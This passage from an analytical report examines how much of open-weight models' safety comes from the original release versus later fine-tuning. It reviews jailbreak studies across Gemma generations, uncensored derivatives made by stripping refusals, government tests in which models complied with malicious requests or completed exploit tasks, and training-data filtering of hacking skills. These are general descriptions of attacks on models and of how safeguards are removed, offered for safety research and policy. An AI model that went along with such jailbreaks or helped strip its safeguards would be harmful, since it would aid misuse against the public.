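Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. The total is the variance between releases plus the variance within each release's family. Each family average is 10 points from the overall average, so the variance between releases is 100. Within each family, the derivatives are 5, 0 and 5 points from the family average, so the variance is about 17. The choice of release therefore accounts for 100 of the 117, or 86%.

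| Population | Derivatives of A | Derivatives of B | Variance due to the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning changes little | 75, 80, 85 | 55, 60, 65 | 86% |
| Fine-tuning changes a lot | 62, 80, 98 | 42, 60, 78 | 32% |
| As in the first row, but 2% of each family is uncensored and scores 5 | mostly 75, 80, 85 | mostly 55, 60, 65 | 49% |

The last row assumes that 2% of derivatives are uncensored, which is roughly the proportion that people publish as such. These few models cut the release's share almost in half, although the other 98% are unchanged. A single percentage for the whole population would therefore be misleading, and anyone who does this calculation should report ordinary and uncensored derivatives separately.

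Releasers could still affect the population's safety even if the percentage were low. If both laboratories improved their safety training and every derivative in the first two rows gained two points, the percentages would stay the same, because they describe how derivatives differ from one another. A laboratory can raise the scores of a whole family without changing those differences.

### What existing tests can show

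To measure properly how far releasers determine the safety of the population, researchers would need to run the same test on a random sample of derivatives from each of a few dozen popular releases, and no published dataset comes close to that.

Han and Takahashi tested relatives of four releases, but they picked the models by hand and deliberately included some unusual ones. The results are mixed. Five models appear to be true derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and their scores span 12 points on harmful misuse and 21 on help with cyberattacks. Meta's pretrained and instruct versions differ by 17 points on misuse and 35 on cyberattacks, so Meta's own training made more difference than the five outside developers' changes. However, the scores of the four Qwen3-1.7B derivatives span 32 points on misuse.

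Laboratory experiments that put several releases through the same fine-tuning give a cleaner comparison, but their results also conflict. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, Gemma gave the fewest harmful answers and Mistral the most, before fine-tuning and after three rounds of it, and the gap between them grew from 50 points to 60. For comparison, Llama's final rate of harmful answers was about 21 points higher when the last task was science questions than when it was something else.

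The same experiments show a second way in which releasers matter. Gemma and Llama started less than four points apart and finished 25 points apart. A test of the two releases on launch day would have found them about equally safe and missed the difference that mattered most for their derivatives.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues' maths experiment suggests the opposite. Qwen3-4B's rate of unsafe replies began 22 points above Llama-3.1-8B's, but after the same training the gap was under two points. In that case, we could infer almost nothing about the derivatives' safety from knowing which release they came from.

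*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a much larger study, compares official models with one another. Al Hasan and Biswas gave 21 open-weight models prompts from four public benchmarks and collected more than seven million replies. They conclude that refusal and harmful compliance vary less within a family, such as Llama or Qwen, than between families. Their statistical test makes the same kind of comparison as the example above, with generations of a family in place of derivatives. With so few generations, the differences between families could be due to chance (p = 0.07 for refusing harmless requests and 0.14 for harmful compliance).

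One of their models shows how much depends on who counts as the releaser. DeepSeek-R1-7B complied with 29.7% of the harmful prompts in one benchmark, compared with 0.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Al Hasan and Biswas treat this as a difference between the DeepSeek and Qwen families. But DeepSeek made its 7-billion-parameter R1 model by fine-tuning a Qwen model on R1's output, so in a family tree it is a Qwen derivative, and the same 30-point gap becomes evidence that modifiers matter more than releasers. (The two didn't start from quite the same Qwen model, so some of the gap could predate DeepSeek's training.)

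### Newer releases are not reliably safer

The best evidence on successive releases concerns Google's Gemma family. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) attacked all four generations with software that evolves jailbreaks from 400 harmful requests. The software varies the trick and the way the text is disguised, and keeps the most successful attack for each of 288 combinations of trick, disguise and type of harm. An attack counts as successful if a language model classifies the reply as harmful and not a refusal. The table gives success rates in percent.

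| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 9 billion | 12 billion | 31 billion |
| Original requests, no jailbreak | 5.2 | 5.2 | 11.3 | 4.6 |
| Bred attacks, all types | 21.3 | 19.0 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
| Bred attacks, cybercrime | 70.4 | 47.2 | 83.3 | 1.9 |
| Bred attacks, misinformation | 7.4 | 16.7 | 79.6 | 52.8 |

Gemma 3 was the least safe of the four, and Gemma 4 the safest. Gemma 2 withstood 81% of the attacks and Gemma 3 withstood 66%, a relative loss of 18%. The scales aren't directly comparable, but in the earlier calculation, which assumed a loss of a tenth per step, the average derivative lost only 12% across all its generations. Moving to a less safe release could therefore reduce safety more than the drift it is supposed to undo.

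The size of that drop is uncertain. Mitra ran each experiment three times, and Gemma 2's results ranged from 9.7% to 30.6%, though every Gemma 3 result was higher than every Gemma 2 result. A larger judge model agreed with only 74% of the harmful verdicts it checked. The models also grew with each generation, so size could explain part of the pattern. Mitra suspects that adding image input disturbed Gemma 3's safety training, but Gemma 4 accepts images too and did best overall.

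Attacks developed against one generation of models seldom worked on another, with success rates between 1.4% and 7.9%. This slightly supports the case for a refresh, because attackers need new jailbreaks when a new model is released. But newer attacks failed on older models just as often, so the failures are weak evidence that safety training had improved.

At least one DeepSeek release was also less secure than an earlier one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested three DeepSeek models in 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure was R1-0528, released that May, although V3.1 came out about three months later. Even R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The announcement is openly partisan,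 and quotes the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates". That is a reason for some caution about the comparison between countries, but it shouldn't affect the ranking of DeepSeek's own models.

Other families changed less. In Al Hasan and Biswas' tests with hate speech, Llama models from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 produced harmful replies less than 0.12% of the time, while their refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.6% to 8.6%. Qwen improved slightly between versions 1.5 and 2.5. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that, among models that handle images, a newer Qwen model refused slightly more often than its predecessor, while a newer Pixtral model from Mistral refused slightly less often. These comparisons include only the original 2025 version of OpenAI's gpt-oss, so there is no trend to report for it yet.

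More recent releases still differ widely in safety between laboratories. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language study, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave unsafe answers to 23.6% of about 9,400 questions. Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 gave far fewer unsafe answers than DeepSeek-V3.2 or Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5. The safety of the population may therefore depend more on which laboratory's models developers switch to than on whether those models are new.

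A release can also look safer on a chat benchmark but offer no protection when the model works as an agent, the setting where its skills are most dangerous. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking and seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. But when the testers had it take many steps on its own to turn a software flaw into a working attack, it didn't refuse any of the ten tasks.

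### Which safety measures survive modification

A releaser controls a model only until the weights are public, so safety measures are useful only if they still have some effect after other people modify the model.

In at least some releases, such as Gemma 2, refusal training survives ordinary fine-tuning better than its reputation suggests. But it offers very little protection against anyone who tries to remove it. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals in place and describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

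Filtering the training data tries to prevent a model from learning dangerous material at all, whereas refusal training teaches it to withhold what it knows. Removing a filtered model's refusals doesn't supply the missing knowledge, and neither does fine-tuning it on legal questions or merging it with another model that never had the knowledge. Somebody would have to teach it the dangerous material deliberately. Casper and colleagues accept that enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make doing so slow and expensive.

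How long the effects of filtering training data last depends on what the laboratory removes. Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence as showing that removing whole fields of science or engineering gives more durable protection, and several experiments have greatly reduced what models know about biological threats. Removing toxic text, or text that might weaken a model's tendency to refuse, has less durable effects, probably because a few thousand training examples are enough to change a model's habits but not to teach it a whole field of science.

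Filtering can also fail for reasons nobody fully understands. Casper and colleagues cite Wallace and colleagues, who found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues also describe a filter by O'Brien and colleagues that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model but removed many harmless documents. Laboratories rarely publish how much they filtered, which makes it hard to tell why one attempt worked and another didn't.

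Hacking is probably the hardest case for filtering, because a description of a software flaw helps both the attacker and the person trying to fix it, and much of the skill involved is ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit a dangerous ability so closely tied to a useful one.

The remaining measure is to attack the model before releasing it. The laboratory fine-tunes a private copy to comply with harmful requests and then measures what it can do, as Thinking Machines did with its Inkling models. Ideally, it also gives the copy any extra training that a capable attacker might. The test doesn't protect anyone by itself, but the laboratory learns what uncensored copies will be able to do while there is still time to filter more data, delay the release or keep the weights private.

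The reliability of the result depends on how strong the attack is. A laboratory that spends a day on the attack may miss what a determined group could achieve in a month, and it has a commercial reason not to test too thoroughly. Casper and colleagues treat designing these tests as an unsolved problem in its own right.

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and used the time for safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A delay like this gives defenders time to use the new model to find and fix software flaws before attackers have it. Unlike refusal training, those fixes remain in place however the model is later modified.

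### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 is the clearest recent example of a laboratory trying to limit what an open model can do. According to the announcement on the Kimi website, it is "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", meaning that Moonshot gave Kimi K3 much more reinforcement learning.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

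Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the attacker chooses. Constantin (2026) gives the comparison with other open models in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

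| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but prevented only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. Someone choosing between uncensored copies of the two releases would find the new one more than twice as capable at this kind of attack, despite the filter.

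ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes Moonshot as not wanting to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a more modest aim than keeping the skill low. By the company's own figures, the released model met that aim. It scored below DeepSeek's open model, which the unfiltered version would have beaten, and Moonshot says it is also behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

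This standard loosens whenever a closed model improves, because an open model may then reach a higher level without extending the frontier. A laboratory could follow the rule with every release while the best uncensored model became more dangerous each time.

Tests by government institutes suggest that this is roughly what has happened. When NIST and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed Kimi K3 in July, they found it the strongest open-weight model at exploiting flaws. Yet it never achieved full control in any of 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports, while the best models they compared it with managed 20 on average. (Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, which also required running the attacker's code, so Moonshot's test is probably the easier one.)

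By December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had become the first open-weight model to perform about as well in AISI's tests as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the tests, which used three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot published the weights in November, about five months after Anthropic's release. That delay is within the four to seven months that AISI had estimated in July, so the filter doesn't seem to have put Moonshot noticeably further behind.

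Moonshot's comparison is also a weaker test of filtering than it appears. If K3.1 Pro kept Kimi K3's pretrained weights, as the announcement implies, the filter could only have affected what the model learned later. K3.1 Pro would still have whatever Kimi K3 learned about hacking in pretraining, whereas the durable results that Casper and colleagues describe come from removing material before a model learns it. The comparison also doesn't show how much extra security training would recover the missing 9.5 points. Most hobbyists couldn't afford that training for a model with nearly three trillion parameters, but a well-funded group probably could.

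Still, Moonshot published the score with and without the filter, which few laboratories have done. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same comparison. A third score, measured after someone has tried to train the skill back into the filtered model, would also be useful.

### Where legal duties could fall

The usual argument for regulating releasers is that 52 models are the source of 80% of fine-tunes, so a regulator could influence most derivatives by dealing with a few dozen companies. These companies are also the only ones that can filter the original training data or test a model before anyone else has the weights.

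Critics answer that most of the important releasers are now Chinese, and that a Western regulator has little power over a company that publishes free downloads from abroad. China's own rules may matter more. In October 2026, the Chinese government proposed export controls on AI-driven technology for generating malware and on some tools for finding software flaws, ChinaTechNews reports. It isn't clear whether a general-purpose model would be covered. Critics also argue that duties on new releases don't affect old ones, which people can still download and modify.

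Others object to the restrictions themselves. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, especially old systems that rarely get a security review. Toh and Jain, by contrast, want the most capable models kept from open download. A filter as mild as Moonshot's is unlikely to satisfy either side because it removes some defensive skill but leaves most of the offensive skill.

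The European Union has gone furthest in writing such duties into law, but its strictest rules do not cover most of the popular starting points for fine-tuning. The AI Act requires risk assessment and mitigation for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and it presumes that a model does so if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ operations at the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, or a fourteenth of the threshold. The threshold makes sense for preventing catastrophic misuse, since the largest models are the most capable, but the small models that hobbyists fine-tune matter far more for raising the safety of the average derivative.

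Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model also takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. These duties cover only the modification. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original took to train, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

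Almost no derivative on Hugging Face could reach this threshold. For Llama-3-8B, a third of the original training is about five trillion tokens. A hobbyist who trains on 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, five times over, uses 25 million tokens, or 1/200,000 of that amount. Even DeepSeek's extra training for V3.1-Base used only about 6% as many tokens as the original training. Removing a model's refusals does the most damage to safeguards, but it can take even less computing power than the hobbyist's training, so it is among the modifications least likely to reach the threshold.

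The Commission presumably set the threshold high to spare small developers. Simply lowering it would be a poor remedy, because many makers of the hub's hundreds of thousands of derivatives have done little or no harm to the safeguards. A better-targeted rule could apply to anyone who deliberately removes safeguards from a highly capable model and publishes the result, however little computing power they use. It would need an exception for security research, and it would be difficult to enforce because many uploaders use pseudonyms and can live anywhere.

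Model hubs are easier to find. Hugging Face can see every upload to its site, and a few accounts produce most of the compressed copies of uncensored models. The objections to removing models from hubs are that copies survive on other sites, and that a company shouldn't have to judge a model's purpose from its maker's description.

Testing models would be a lighter duty for a hub than judging them. The hub could run a short standard safety test on each language model that passes, say, 200 downloads, and show the result beside its parent's. Since about 86% of models never reach that number, the amount of testing might be manageable. To avoid the problems in Han and Takahashi's audit, the hub would have to test models without a system prompt telling them to refuse, and check that the replies made sense. The results would then also form the first dataset that could show how much of a derivative's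 safety comes from its base release.
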